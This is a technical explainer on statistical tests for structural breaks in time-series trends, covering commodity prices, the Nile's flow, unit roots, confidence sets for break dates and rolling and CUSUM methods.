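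Grilli and Yang (1988), in *Primary Commodity Prices, Manufactured Goods Prices, and the Terms of Trade of Developing Countries*, assembled a price index for 24 commodities from 1900 to 1986. They estimated that non-fuel commodity prices fell by 0.6% a year relative to manufactures. But commodity prices crashed around 1921, after the boom that followed the First World War. Cuddington and Urzúa (1989), in *Trends and Cycles in the Net Barter Terms of Trade*, allowed for a one-time drop at that point and found no significant continuing decline.

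A single drop can look like a long decline. Suppose the relative price of commodities is constant except for a permanent fall of one third in 1921. A line fitted to its logarithm from 1900 to 1986 falls by 0.51% a year, close to Grilli and Yang's estimate. The line falls by 0.39% a year if the window starts in 1910 and by 0.26% if it starts in 1915. It is flat if the window starts in 1921 or later.

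The trend estimate also depends on whether the series has a unit root. If it does, the crash is one of many permanent shocks, and the drift is very uncertain because the series is so volatile. For example, if the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 10%, the 86 steps from 1900 to 1986 give a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. An estimated decline of 0.6% a year would then have a 95% range from a fall of 2.7% to a rise of 1.5% a year. With a unit root, therefore, the data can neither confirm the hypothesis nor rule it out.

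Harvey, Kellard and colleagues (2010), in *The Prebisch-Singer Hypothesis: Four Centuries of Evidence*, applied robust trend tests to the prices of 25 commodities, with some records going back to 1650. They found a significant downward trend in 11 of them over all or part of the record. If none of the 25 had a trend, we would expect only one or two false findings at the 5% level, so some commodities probably did become cheaper over long periods. But the result doesn't support a general law that all commodity prices fall.

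The break methods showed that the decline in the index after 1900 depends heavily on how the analyst treats the 1921 crash. They could not establish whether the crash was a unique event or one of a series of downward steps that will continue. This matters for forecasts because a steady decline of 0.6% a year would reduce relative commodity prices by another 26% over the next 50 years, while a single level shift in 1921 gives no reason to expect a further fall.

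## How do statistical tests decide whether and when a trend broke?

A break test compares a single model fitted to the whole window with separate models fitted to the parts before and after some date. Separate models always fit at least as well as a single one, so the test checks whether the improvement is larger than noise alone would produce. The methods below differ in how much the analyst must know beforehand about the date of the break, the number of breaks and the persistence of the noise.

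In *Testing and Dating of Structural Changes in Practice*, Zeileis, Kleiber and colleagues use the yearly flow of the Nile at Aswan from 1871 to 1970, in units of 100 million cubic metres. A line fitted to all hundred years falls by 2.7 units a year, but a line fitted from 1899 rises by 0.7 units a year, and a break in the series explains why the start date changes the sign of the trend.

### A break at a known date

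The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test in 1960. The analyst names a date, fits the model to the whole sample, and then fits it separately to the years before and after the date. If S is the sum of squared residuals from the single model, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two parts, then

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)].

Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in each part (one for a mean, two for a line's intercept and slope). The numerator is the reduction in squared error per extra coefficient, and the denominator estimates the noise variance. Without a break, F is typically around 1, and in a large sample it exceeds a threshold of 3.84 for k = 1, or 3.00 for k = 2, only 5% of the time. For a hinge, the two lines must meet, so the break adds only one coefficient. The numerator is then the whole reduction in squared error, and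 the denominator is the remaining squared error divided by n − 3.

The simplest model of the Nile's flow is a constant mean, which can be tested for a change after 1898. A single mean leaves a total squared error of 2.835 million and separate means for the two periods leave 1.597 million, so F = 1.238/(1.597/98) = 75.9. The mean was 1,098 up to 1898 and 850 afterwards. The long decline in the fitted line comes almost entirely from this drop, because the flow rose slightly within each period.

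The formula assumes independent noise with the same variance on both sides of the date. It also assumes that the analyst chose the date for a reason unrelated to the data, such as a change of law or central bank chairman. Even then, a significant result may reflect a change at some other date, as Boldea and Hall (2025) caution in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*. For example, a Chow test on the Nile data for a break after 1920 gives F = 17.1, far above 3.84, although the mean flow was 840 between 1899 and 1920 and 854 afterward. The significant result comes from the drop of 1899, which lies inside the test's first segment.

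### A break at an unknown date

Richard Quandt suggested in 1960 that an analyst who doesn't know the break date should calculate the F statistic at every possible date and take the largest. The date with the largest F also leaves the smallest squared error, so the same search estimates the break date. Here are some of the candidate dates for the Nile.

| Last year before the break | Mean before | Mean after | Squared error left (millions) | F |
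|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 1,071 | 881 | 2.26 | 24.9 |
| 1897 | 1,098 | 853 | 1.66 | 69.5 |
| 1898 | 1,098 | 850 | 1.60 | 75.9 |
| 1899 | 1,087 | 851 | 1.69 | 66.1 |
| 1910 | 1,026 | 848 | 2.08 | 35.8 |
| 1920 | 984 | 854 | 2.41 | 17.1 |

The largest of many statistics is bound to be larger than a typical one, so 3.84 is too low a threshold for it. For three decades nobody had a general replacement. In 1993, Donald Andrews derived the large-sample distribution of the maximum and tabulated its critical values by simulation. The corrected table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, is based on ten times as many simulations. Its 5% threshold is 8.68 for one coefficient (8.85 in the 1993 table) and 11.72 for two, on a scale where the statistic is k times F. The Nile's statistic of 75.9 is far above both thresholds.

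An analyst who searches for the break date but keeps the threshold of 3.84 will find a break in about 40% of large samples that have none. The software in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) makes this mistake by comparing Chow's F at every candidate date with the ordinary F table at the 5% level. Beaulieu and colleagues avoided this mistake in their test of the warming rate.

The threshold of 8.68 applies to a search that leaves out the first and last 15% of the sample. This *trimming* is necessary because a model fitted to only two or three observations can match almost any values, which makes the statistic erratic near the ends. Andrews recommended 15% for analysts who have no better information. Less trimming raises the threshold, because testing more dates increases the chance of a large statistic by luck. The threshold is 9.71 with 5% trimming, 7.87 with 25%, and 3.79 when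 the midpoint is the only candidate. (The exact value for a single date is 3.84, and the small difference is simulation error.) Trimming also excludes break dates in the last 15% of the window, which matters to anyone studying recent change.

Analysts can also combine the statistics by taking their average or an exponentially weighted average instead of the maximum. According to the manual page for *estat sbsingle*, a command in the statistics package Stata, the average is best at detecting small breaks, the exponentially weighted average is better for larger ones, and the maximum has much less power than either. But in the page's own example, a model of the US federal funds rate from 1955 to 2010, the maximum gives a p-value of 0.044, with a break in late 1980, and the average gives 0.147. An analyst who runs both tests and reports only the more striking result is adding a search over tests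 to the search over break dates.

Andrews's thresholds also assume a large sample and explanatory variables that behave the same way throughout it. Hansen (2012) shows in *Structural Breaks* that the thresholds can be unreliable even with about 200 observations. In a forecasting model of US output with seven coefficients, fitted to quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, the largest statistic was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72 (p = 0.008). Hansen then simulated many series from a model without a break, using random noise scaled to the actual residuals, and repeated the whole search on each one. This procedure, called a *bootstrap*, gave a p-value of 0.106, so the break was no longer significant even at the 10% level. Boldea and Hall recommend always using a bootstrap, even when the tabulated values should in principle be valid.

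A significant test shows that the series changed, but not why. Zeileis and colleagues call the first Aswan dam the obvious reason for the drop in the Nile's flow. But the dam was not finished until 1902, so it is a poor explanation for low readings that begin in 1899.

### Several breaks

With more than one break, the estimated dates are still the set that leaves the smallest total squared error, but the number of possible sets can be very large. Five breaks can be placed among a hundred observations in about 71.5 million ways. In *Computation and Analysis of Multiple Structural Change Models*, Bai and Perron avoid trying them all by using dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones.

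1. Set a minimum segment length, commonly 15% of the sample.
2. Fit the model to every permitted segment and store its squared error. A hundred observations have at most 5,050 segments.
3. For every possible end date, find the single break that best divides the data up to that date, and store the total error.
4. To place two breaks, try every position for the last one. For each, add the error of the final segment to the stored one-break error for the data before it, and keep the smallest sum.
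5. Continue in the same way for three breaks, four breaks and so on.

Step 4 works because, wherever the last break falls, the earlier breaks must be the best ones for the data before it, and the computer has already found those. Step 2 takes nearly all the computation, so allowing another break adds very little. This procedure finds the true minimum, whereas finding one break, splitting the sample there and repeating may not.

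Adding breaks always reduces the squared error, so the number of breaks has to be chosen some other way. One approach is to test in sequence, starting with no break against one. If the test rejects no break, the analyst tests each of the two segments for a further break, and continues until no test rejects. Each round adds another chance of a false finding, so Boldea and Hall suggest testing at the 1% level when allowing up to five breaks, which keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%.

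The sequence of tests can stop too early. If a series jumps up and later falls back by the same amount, allowing for one break may improve the fit so little that the first test finds no break, and the analyst never tests for two. Bai and Perron therefore also provide "double maximum" tests, which compare having no breaks with having any number up to a limit.

The other approach is to penalize each added break. The analyst picks the number of breaks with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which equals n ln(S/n) + p ln n, where S is now the total squared error and p is the number of estimated parameters. A break in the mean adds two parameters, the new mean and the date, so with a hundred observations it raises the penalty term, p ln n, by 2 ln 100 = 9.2. In the Nile data, the first break reduces n ln(S/n) by 57.4, far more than the penalty. The best second break, after 1953,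 reduces it by only 2.8, so the BIC is lowest with one break.

The BIC doesn't always match the tests. Zeileis and colleagues also examined monthly figures for car drivers killed or seriously injured in Great Britain from 1969 to 1984. Their tests found at least one break, but the BIC selected none. The model predicted each month from earlier months, and Bai and Perron had warned that the BIC can perform badly in such models. Zeileis and colleagues instead judged the number of breaks by eye, settling on two because their plots had two clear peaks. The dates are persuasive because one peak was in October 1973, during the first oil crisis, and the other was in January 1983, when a seat-belt law took effect.

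### Why a slope on time needs different tests

These methods work for a mean, or for a relationship between variables that have no trend. But Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain that the standard theory doesn't cover the slope of a series on time. The theory requires the averages of the explanatory variables to approach fixed values as the sample grows. Here the explanatory variable is the date, so its average keeps increasing.

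The thresholds for a break in a slope differ from those for a break in a mean because the distribution of the largest statistic depends on how the statistics at different dates are correlated. Andrews's table relies on every observation carrying the same amount of information, as it does for a mean. For a slope, observations far from the middle of the window count for more, which changes the correlations. If time is measured as a fraction of the sample, from 0 to 1, some of the results still hold, but the ordinary critical values do not. The documentation of mbreaks, a package that carries out Bai and Perron's procedures, restricts it to explanatory variables and errors without trends, but the package does not prevent a user from entering the date as an explanatory variable.

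The search algorithm is also limited when the data have trends, because step 2 fits each segment separately. That works if the lines can jump at the break, but not if they have to meet. Doornik (2022), in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, illustrates this with six observations and a hinge after the third. A hinge needs one variable that runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and another that runs 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. The algorithm instead uses 1, 2, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 4, 5, 6, which forces a particular jump into the fitted line. Doornik's alternative starts with a set of dates, then removes one at a time and looks for a better replacement, until no replacement helps. It can handle hinges, but it may miss the best set of dates.

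Looking for breaks one at a time is also unreliable. When a mean shifts twice and the analyst allows for only one break, the estimated date still converges to one of the two true dates. Casini and Perron report Yang's finding that this doesn't hold for changes in slope. Suppose a series without noise has a slope of 0 in the first third of the window, 1 in the second and 2 in the last. A trend line with a single bend in the middle of the window, where the slope doesn't change, fits better than one with a bend at either true date. Yang proposes dating the breaks in the differences between consecutive observations, because a change in the series' slope shifts the mean of those differences. Doornik's simulations support this.

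Smooth curvature can also produce a spurious break, as it may have done for global temperature. If the true trend is a parabola, fitting a separate line to each half of the window removes fifteen sixteenths of the squared error left by a single line, ignoring noise. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* proves that this kind of improvement doesn't shrink as data accumulate, whereas it vanishes if the trend is straight.

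### Breaks that look like unit roots

The most serious complication is persistence in the noise. In the Nile data, the correlation between one year's deviation from the overall mean and the next year's is 0.50, but it is only 0.16 when deviations are measured from separate means for the years before and after the drop. Most of the apparent persistence came from the unmodelled drop, which put nearly all the early years above the overall mean and most of the later ones below it.

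Pierre Perron's 1989 reply to Nelson and Plosser relies on this effect. The usual unit-root test fits an unbroken line and checks whether deviations from it tend to shrink. Perron first added a break to the line, at 1929 or 1973, and then tested the deviations from the broken line.

Critics replied that he hadn't chosen those dates independently of the data, because people remember 1929 and 1973 for the sharp falls in output that followed. In 1992 Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews made choosing the date part of the test. Their method tries every date, keeps the one that gives the strongest evidence against a unit root, and uses stricter critical values to account for that selection. The test has three versions, which allow for a break in the level, in the slope, or in both. *Can Renewable Energy Mitigate Inflationary Pressures from Energy Imports* (2026) describes them in an application to Turkey.

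Treating the break date as unknown weakened Perron's case. *Recursive and sequential tests of the unit root and trend break hypotheses* applied methods of this type to postwar output in seven rich countries. The tests could not reject a unit root for five, including the United States, although Japan's output seemed to return to a shifted trend. Failing to reject a unit root doesn't prove that there is one, and searching over dates makes rejection harder.

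The null hypothesis of the Zivot–Andrews test is a unit root with no break. A series with both a unit root and a break fits neither that hypothesis nor the alternative, so the break can lead the test to reject a unit root that is present. A later test by Junsoo Lee and Mark Strazicich allows for breaks under both hypotheses.

### Tests that work with or without a unit root

Kejriwal and Perron described a circular problem in *A sequential procedure to determine the number of breaks in trend* (2010). An analyst testing for a break in the trend needs to know whether the noise has a unit root, because the critical values depend on it, but testing for a unit root requires knowing whether the trend has a break.

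Perron and Yabu (2007), in *Testing for Shifts in Trend with an Integrated or Stationary Noise Component*, found a way out of the circle. For each candidate date, their test goes through these steps:

1. Fit the line with a break at that date and keep the residuals.
2. Estimate ρ, the fraction of each residual that carries over to the next, and correct the estimate upwards, because such estimates tend to be too low.
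3. If the estimate is close enough to 1, replace it with exactly 1. In Kejriwal and Perron's version, "close enough" means within 1/√n, so with a hundred observations anything from 0.9 upwards becomes 1.
4. Subtract that fraction of the previous observation from each observation, do the same to the explanatory variables, refit, and calculate the statistic for a change of slope.

The test then combines the statistics from all the admissible dates using the exponential average.

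Step 3 is important because an estimate of ρ slightly below 1 would distort the test when the true value is exactly 1, and rounding up removes the distortion. If ρ is set to 1, the test compares the average change per period before and after the date. The choice of the exponential average also matters, because its critical values are almost the same whether or not shocks fade. In Kejriwal and Perron's table, the 5% threshold for finding a second slope change, with 15% trimming, is 2.19 if shocks fade and 2.22 if they don't. An analyst can use the larger value without knowing which case applies.

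Kejriwal and Perron extended the test to several breaks. Their procedure estimates the best dates for a given number of breaks, applies the Perron–Yabu test within each segment, and adds a break if the largest test statistic exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with the number of segments, to about 3.2 for a sixth break, because each segment adds another chance of a false positive.

Their simulations show how much data this requires. In one set, the slope rose halfway through a series of 120 observations by half the standard deviation of a single shock, which left the series 30 of those standard deviations above its old path by the end. With ρ = 0.5, the procedure found exactly one break in 92% of the simulated series. With a unit root, it found exactly one in 59% and none in 32%. When the unit-root series were twice as long, it found exactly one in 87%. When the level and slope both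 changed, it found too many breaks in about 20% of the 120-observation series with ρ = 0.5.

If a series has a unit root and its breaks only shift its level, no amount of data is enough to determine the number of breaks. Every shock to such a series is permanent, so a level shift of fixed size looks like any other shock unless it is unusually large.

Doornik judges a trend-break test by Harvey, Leybourne and Taylor to be easier to carry out than Perron and Yabu's, but less reliable at limiting false findings when the noise has a unit root. His own test runs the standard search on both the series and its changes, and takes the larger statistic. He also gives simple approximations for its critical values. For earlier tests, these values are sometimes scattered across several publications or embedded in downloadable code.

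Perron and Yabu's test indicates whether the trend broke. Dating the break is a separate problem with the same circularity. If shocks fade, the best estimate of the break date comes from the series itself. Estimates from its period-to-period changes are then useless in large samples when the model allows for a jump in level, because the method picks the date with the largest one-period movement in the noise. If shocks are permanent (a unit root), using the changes is generally better, and a jump in level can't be dated from the series itself.

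Harvey and Leybourne (2013), in *Break date estimation for models with deterministic structural change*, use the data to choose ρ. They try values of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and 1. For each value and each candidate date, they subtract that fraction of the previous observation from each observation, fit the broken line and record the squared error. The estimated break date is the one with the smallest error across all combinations. In simulations with 150 and 300 observations, this hybrid was nearly always about as accurate as the better of the two simple methods, and sometimes more accurate than both. A finer grid of 101 values made almost no difference. In theory the method fails when ρ lies between 0.9875 and 1, but in the simulations it still performed close to the best alternative in that range.

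The hybrid, like every method that minimizes squared error, returns a break date even if the trend never broke. In Hansen's model of US output, no break was significant under the bootstrap, but the squared error was still lowest for a break in the last quarter of 1980. It was nearly as low at other dates, and Hansen read this poorly defined minimum as a sign of a weak break or none.

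## How certain are a break date and the slopes on either side of it?

An analyst who finds a break usually fits a new trend line to the data after it, so the estimated break date becomes the start date of the new trend. That date is estimated from the same noisy data as the slope. Error bars calculated as if the date were known therefore leave out part of the uncertainty.

In the Nile record, moving the start date a few years earlier can change the slope a lot. A line fitted from 1899, just after the best-fitting break, rises by 0.7 units a year, as do lines fitted from 1902 and 1904. But a line fitted from 1896 falls by 0.2 units a year, and one fitted from 1893 falls by 1.2, because they include high readings from before the drop. Starting too late only loses a few readings from after the drop.

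### Bai's interval for the date

The standard confidence interval for a break date comes from Bai's *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models* (1997). In the simplest case, the mean shifts by δ and the noise is independent, with the same standard deviation σ before and after. The 95% interval then extends about 11σ²/δ² observations on each side of the estimated date, plus or minus one for rounding. For the Nile, σ is 128 and δ is 248, which gives about three years on each side, so the 95% interval for the last year before the drop runs from 1895 to 1901.

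The length of the series doesn't appear in this formula. Distant observations help to estimate the two means, but only those near the break carry information about when the mean changed, so another century of readings would hardly narrow the interval for the date of the Nile's drop. Halving the size of the shift, however, makes the interval four times as wide.

Many shifts that matter in practice are small compared with the noise. *Estimation of a Structural Break Point* gives the example of US output, whose quarterly growth rate had a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between 1970 and 2018. A fall of 0.25 points in average quarterly growth would slow annual growth by about one percentage point, which is a major change. Yet for a break of this size, Bai's formula gives an interval that extends 28 years on each side of the estimated date, in a series that covers only 48 years.

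The formula is also unreliable for small breaks. Its derivation assumes that, in a long enough series, any reasonable test would be certain to find the break, so that only its exact date is in doubt. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break*, checked what happens when this assumption fails. For each size of shift, they simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations whose mean shifts halfway through. The table compares Bai's 95% interval with their alternative. Coverage is the share of simulations in which the interval or set contains the true date.

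| Shift, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance that a 5% test finds a break | Coverage of Bai's interval | Average dates in it | Coverage of Elliott and Müller's set | Average dates in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43% | 70% | 54 | 95% | 78 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 89% | 32 | 95% | 42 |
| 1.2 | 100% | 94% | 16 | 95% | 22 |
| 1.6 | 100% | 96% | 10 | 95% | 15 |

With the smallest shift, 0.4, Bai's interval misses the true date 30% of the time instead of the intended 5%. One reason is that the analyst has to use the estimated shift in the formula. The search picks the date with the sharpest contrast between the two sides, so it tends to exaggerate a small shift, which makes the interval too short. With the true shift, the interval would extend 69 observations each way and cover the entire series.

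As the second row shows, a break can be too small for Bai's formula to give an accurate interval, even when tests nearly always detect the break. Elliott and Müller calculate that with 180 quarters of US data, average growth would have to change by more than 3.5 percentage points a year for the interval to be reasonably accurate. The Nile's drop is 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise, so its interval is probably reliable.

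### Keeping every date that passes a test

Elliott and Müller's alternative tests each possible date in turn and keeps those that it can't reject. For a shift in the mean, it works like this:

1. Take a candidate date, fit separate means before and after it, and calculate the residuals.
2. Within each part, keep a running total of the residuals. If the candidate is wrong, the real break lies inside one of the parts. The residuals there are mostly on one side of zero before the real break and on the other side after it, so the running total drifts far from zero.
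3. Square the running totals, add them up within each part, and divide by the square of that part's length and by the noise variance. The test statistic is the sum of the two results.
4. Keep the date if the statistic is below 0.745, the threshold for a 95% set.

At the true date, the fitted means fully account for the break, so the chance of wrongly rejecting that date is about 5% regardless of the break's size. This explains the steady 95% in the table.

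For the Nile, assuming independent noise with constant variance, this method keeps twelve possible break dates, 1892 to 1903, while Bai's interval contains seven. The slope after the break ranges from −1.2 to +0.7 across those twelve dates, so we can't tell from the record whether the flow was rising or falling after the drop. Even with the date fixed at 1898, the slope is 0.7 with a standard error of about 0.7.

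The set has reliable coverage, but it is wide. For the smallest shift in the table, it contains 78 of the 100 dates on average, which makes it almost useless for identifying a cause. It is wider than Bai's interval even when the break is large and both methods have the right coverage. The set can also consist of several separate stretches of dates, which means that the one break could plausibly lie in any of them, not that there were several breaks. If the series has no break, the set will usually include most dates. If the series has several large breaks, the test may reject every date, leaving the set empty.

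The 0.745 threshold applies to a mean, and a trend needs different thresholds. *Confidence sets for the date of a break in level and trend* develops tests for a change in level, slope or both, with one version for shocks that fade and another for unit roots. It suggests a preliminary test to choose between them. *GLS estimation and confidence sets for the date of a single break* reports that the estimated date of a trend break can have a lopsided distribution with two peaks. A single date with a symmetric margin of error can then be misleading.

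### The slope after an estimated break

The uncertainty about the break date matters even to an analyst who cares only about the current growth rate. Elliott and Müller (2008), in *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference*, studied the usual procedure of estimating the break date by least squares and then analyzing the later data as if that date were known. They considered a single shift in a mean, somewhere in the middle 70% of the sample. This setup covers a change in the slope of a series with a unit root, because that slope is the mean of the series' period-to-period changes.

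A test of the mean after the break that should reject a true value 5% of the time rejected it up to 29% of the time, so in the worst case a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 71% of the time. Elliott and Müller express the size of the shift as a multiple of the standard error of the mean estimated from the whole sample. The false-rejection rate was above 10% for shifts of less than 5 standard errors, wherever the break fell, and for some break dates it was still above 10% at 11 standard errors.

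Many analysts first test for a break and use the whole series if they don't find one. This makes the problem worse because the test often misses a moderate break, and the analyst then averages over both periods.

Simple methods can make the result valid, but they can lose a lot of precision. One is to raise the threshold for the t-statistic from 1.96 to about 4.9, which makes the confidence interval two and a half times as wide. Another is to use only the last 15% of the data, which is safe if the break came earlier but may discard most of the useful observations. A third is to calculate an interval for the later mean at every date in the confidence set, each at a stricter level, and report the whole range they cover. Elliott and Müller find that this third method works well for large breaks but has little power for moderate ones.

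If the evidence for a break is overwhelming, with a largest F statistic above 90, their own test uses the estimated date and raises the threshold only slightly, to 2.01. Otherwise, it uses a likelihood ratio that weighs many possible break dates and sizes. Even the Nile's F of 75.9 falls short of the cutoff of 90. They show that, for their chosen weighting of possible breaks, no valid test could have average power more than about one percentage point higher.

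They apply it to US productivity growth, which many economists thought had risen in the mid-1990s. The table gives 95% intervals for the growth rate after the break.

| Treatment of the break date | Interval for later growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the fourth quarter of 1995 | 1.36 to 3.42 |
| Estimated as the first quarter of 1997, then treated as known | 1.97 to 3.27 |
| Treated as unknown | 1.99 to 3.37 |

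The estimated increase was 1.1 percentage points, or about four standard errors of the full-sample mean, which is within the range where the usual method is unreliable. A separate test showed no significant break even at the 10% level. Even so, allowing for the unknown break date made the interval only slightly wider, so the usual method, though poor on average, doesn't go badly wrong in every sample.

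### When there may be no true date

Elliott and Müller assume that the series has one abrupt break. If the change was gradual or never happened, the later slope has no true break date to start from. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2020), in *Inference After Estimation of Breaks*, therefore estimate the coefficient that the model would have at the selected date if noise didn't affect the estimate. That coefficient is well defined even when the broken line is only an approximation.

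A search over dates tends to exaggerate the change, and their correction allows for this. They find the values of the estimate that would have led the search to the same date, then base the interval on a normal distribution truncated to those values. This "conditional" interval has the right coverage for each date the search might select, but it can be extremely long.

A simpler "projection" interval is wide enough to cover the coefficients at all candidate dates at once, so it is needlessly wide when the break is obvious. The paper recommends a hybrid of the two for analysts who want the right coverage on average over the dates the search might select.

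The simulations use data on neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles, where the break is a threshold in the minority share of the population instead of a date, but the mathematics is the same. When the simulated data had no break, the ordinary 95% interval for the estimated change contained the true change 75.0% of the time with the Chicago data and 61.5% with the Los Angeles data. The hybrid interval contained it 94.9% of the time with both. When there was one large break, the ordinary interval contained the true change about 95% of the time. The hybrid interval was never longer than the projection interval in the simulations.

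Someone who believes the trend broke once and wants the growth rate since the break needs Elliott and Müller's test. The method of Andrews and colleagues suits someone who wants error bars for a fitted broken line without claiming that the trend really broke at that point. Forecasters can also average over the possible break dates.

### Several series that break together

Adding more series can help to date a shift in a mean, though adding more years of data hardly helps. If a single event affected many countries or industries, an analyst can add up the squared errors of all the series at each candidate date and choose the date with the smallest total. Noise may make the wrong date fit best in one series, but if the series are independent, it will make different dates fit best in the others. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010) shows how to construct a confidence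 interval for the shared date.

For a change of slope where the lines meet, the gain follows from a formula in Kim (2010), in *Common Local Breaks in Time Trends for Large Panel Data*. Take N series with independent noise of standard deviation σ, each with n observations and the same change of slope g. If a share L of the window lies before the break, the standard error of the estimated date is approximately

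2σ / (g√(N n L(1 − L))).

With one series of 40 yearly observations, a break in the middle and a slope change of 0.2σ a year, this gives 3.2 years. With ten such series it gives 1.0 year. (Like Bai's interval, the formula is too optimistic if the break is hard to detect.)

If the series instead share some of their noise, with a correlation of 0.5 between the noise in any two, the standard error with ten series is 2.3 years, and adding more series can't bring it below 2.2. Shared noise pushes the estimated date the same way in every series, so it doesn't average out. Kim (2011), in *Estimating a common deterministic time trend break in large panels*, proves more generally that with strong shared errors, the pooled estimate of the date converges no faster than an estimate from a single series.

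Foster and Rahmstorf found a break in 2013 or 2014 in all five global temperature datasets, but the datasets describe the same weather and use many of the same thermometer readings. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence about the date than agreement among five independent records would be, though it is a useful check on how each group processes the data. AI benchmarks that test the same few models have a similar problem.

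Kim's 2010 paper proposes estimating and removing the shared movements before searching for the break. The analyst takes the period-to-period changes in each series, subtracts their average, and extracts the patterns the series share. Summing these patterns over time gives an estimate of the shared movements, which the analyst subtracts from the original series. The method also lets the individual break dates vary around a common average, since the same event may affect some series later than others.

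The subtraction also removes any part of the slope changes that is proportional to each series' exposure to the shared noise. If the slope changes are exactly proportional to that exposure, nothing remains from which to estimate the break date.

Pooling also cannot correct a lasting change in measurement that affects every series at once. An analyst who pooled EM-DAT's counts of floods, storms and droughts might get a very narrow confidence interval for the break date, but that date would be when recording improved.

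## What do rolling and recursive estimates show, and how long should the window be?

Because an estimated break date is uncertain, an analyst may prefer to repeat the trend estimate over many windows and see how much it varies. There are three standard ways to move the window:

- A *rolling estimate* uses a window of fixed length. Each step adds one new observation and drops the oldest.
- A *recursive estimate*, also called an expanding-window estimate, keeps the start date fixed and moves the end date forward.
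- A *reverse recursive estimate* keeps the end date fixed and moves the start date.

The table shows all three applied to the slope-change series from the first section: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20. The series grows by 1 a year up to year 5 and by 3 a year after that.

| Rolling window | Slope | Recursive window | Slope | Reverse recursive window | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1.00 | 1–5 | 1.00 | 1–10 | 2.15 |
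| 2–6 | 1.40 | 1–6 | 1.29 | 2–10 | 2.33 |
| 3–7 | 2.00 | 1–7 | 1.57 | 3–10 | 2.55 |
| 4–8 | 2.60 | 1–8 | 1.81 | 4–10 | 2.79 |
| 5–9 | 3.00 | 1–9 | 2.00 | 5–10 | 3.00 |
| 6–10 | 3.00 | 1–10 | 2.15 | 6–10 | 3.00 |

The rolling estimate takes four steps to get from the old slope to the new one, because the windows in between include data from before and after the change. An abrupt change therefore looks gradual in a rolling plot, and more gradual still with a longer window. But the plot helps distinguish a slope change from a level shift, because after a level shift the estimate returns to its old value once the jump has left the window. In the first section's level-shift series, for example, the five-year rolling slopes are 1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.0.

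The recursive estimate responds much more slowly, because the early years never leave the window. If the series kept growing by 3 a year, the estimate wouldn't reach 2.8 until year 23. The recursive estimate's advantage is that each value uses only the data up to its end date, so it shows what an analyst would have estimated at the time, if nobody has revised the data since. The research group Epoch AI has used an expanding window in its work on AI capability scores.

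The reverse recursive estimate is the direct check on start-date sensitivity. Its curve shows, for each start date, the slope an analyst would have reported using all the data from that date on. If the curve is flat, the choice of start date hardly matters. The slopes in the last column, which also appeared in the first section, are nearly equal only for the two latest start dates.

With real data, the late-start end of this plot is the noisiest because its windows are the shortest, so the plot needs error bars. Every window also ends on the same observation, and that observation has more influence in short windows. Suppose a series grows by exactly 1 a year for ten years, except that the last reading is 3 too high. As the start date moves later, the reverse recursive slopes are 1.16, 1.20, 1.25, 1.32, 1.43 and 1.60. The single high reading produces what looks like a steady acceleration.

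### Overlapping windows are not independent evidence

Neighbouring estimates usually look alike because they use nearly the same data. A series of 100 observations has 81 rolling windows of length 20, but only five of them can be placed side by side without overlapping. If the noise is independent, the correlation between the slopes of two rolling windows is approximately

1 − 3s + 2s³,

where s is the distance between the windows as a share of their length. For windows of 20 observations that are one step apart, the correlation is 0.85. Ten successive estimates that all show faster growth are therefore much weaker evidence than ten separate measurements would be.

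The correlation becomes negative when the windows are more than about 37% of their length apart, and it reaches −0.41 at about 70%, because an unusual reading near the end of one window is near the start of a later one, where it has the opposite effect on the slope. Suppose again that a series grows by 1 a year, but one reading in the middle is 3 too high. As a five-year window passes over that reading, the rolling slope goes from 1.0 to 1.6, 1.3, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4, and then back to 1.0, which an analyst could easily mistake for a boom followed by a slowdown. Rolling plots of pure noise have similar waves, so a formal test is needed to tell whether the slope varies more than it would from noise alone.

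### The CUSUM test

Brown, Durbin and Evans published a test in 1975 that is based on recursive estimation. It adds up the errors the model makes when it predicts each observation from the earlier ones, hence the name CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". For a series with a constant mean, it works like this:

1. Predict each observation, from the second on, with the average of all the earlier ones.
2. Divide the error by √(1 + 1/(t − 1)), where t is the observation's position in the series. This adjusts for the lower accuracy of predictions based on few observations. The results are the *recursive residuals*.
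3. Keep a running total of the recursive residuals, divided by their standard deviation.
4. Reject a constant mean if the total ever crosses either of the lines ±0.948√(n − k) × (1 + 2(t − k)/(n − k)).

Here n is the number of observations, k is the number of coefficients (1 for a mean), and 0.948 is the value for a 5% test. *estat sbcusum*, Stata's manual page for its version of the test, omits the factor √(n − k) from the printed formula for the lines, but the software company Estima includes it in its example code.

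If the mean is stable, positive and negative errors tend to cancel, and their running total fluctuates around zero. After a break, the errors mostly have the same sign. The yearly changes in the slope-change series are 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, and their recursive residuals are 0, 0, 0, 1.79, 1.46, 1.23, 1.07 and 0.94. The residuals shrink after the break because the average moves toward the new growth rate, but their running total keeps rising.

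Stata's example uses the quarterly growth of US wholesale prices from 1960 to 1990. The largest scaled value of the running total of errors is 1.90, well above the 5% threshold of 0.948 and the 1% threshold of 1.143. The total first crosses the 1% lines around the middle of the period. The crossing date isn't an estimate of the break date, because the errors need time to add up.

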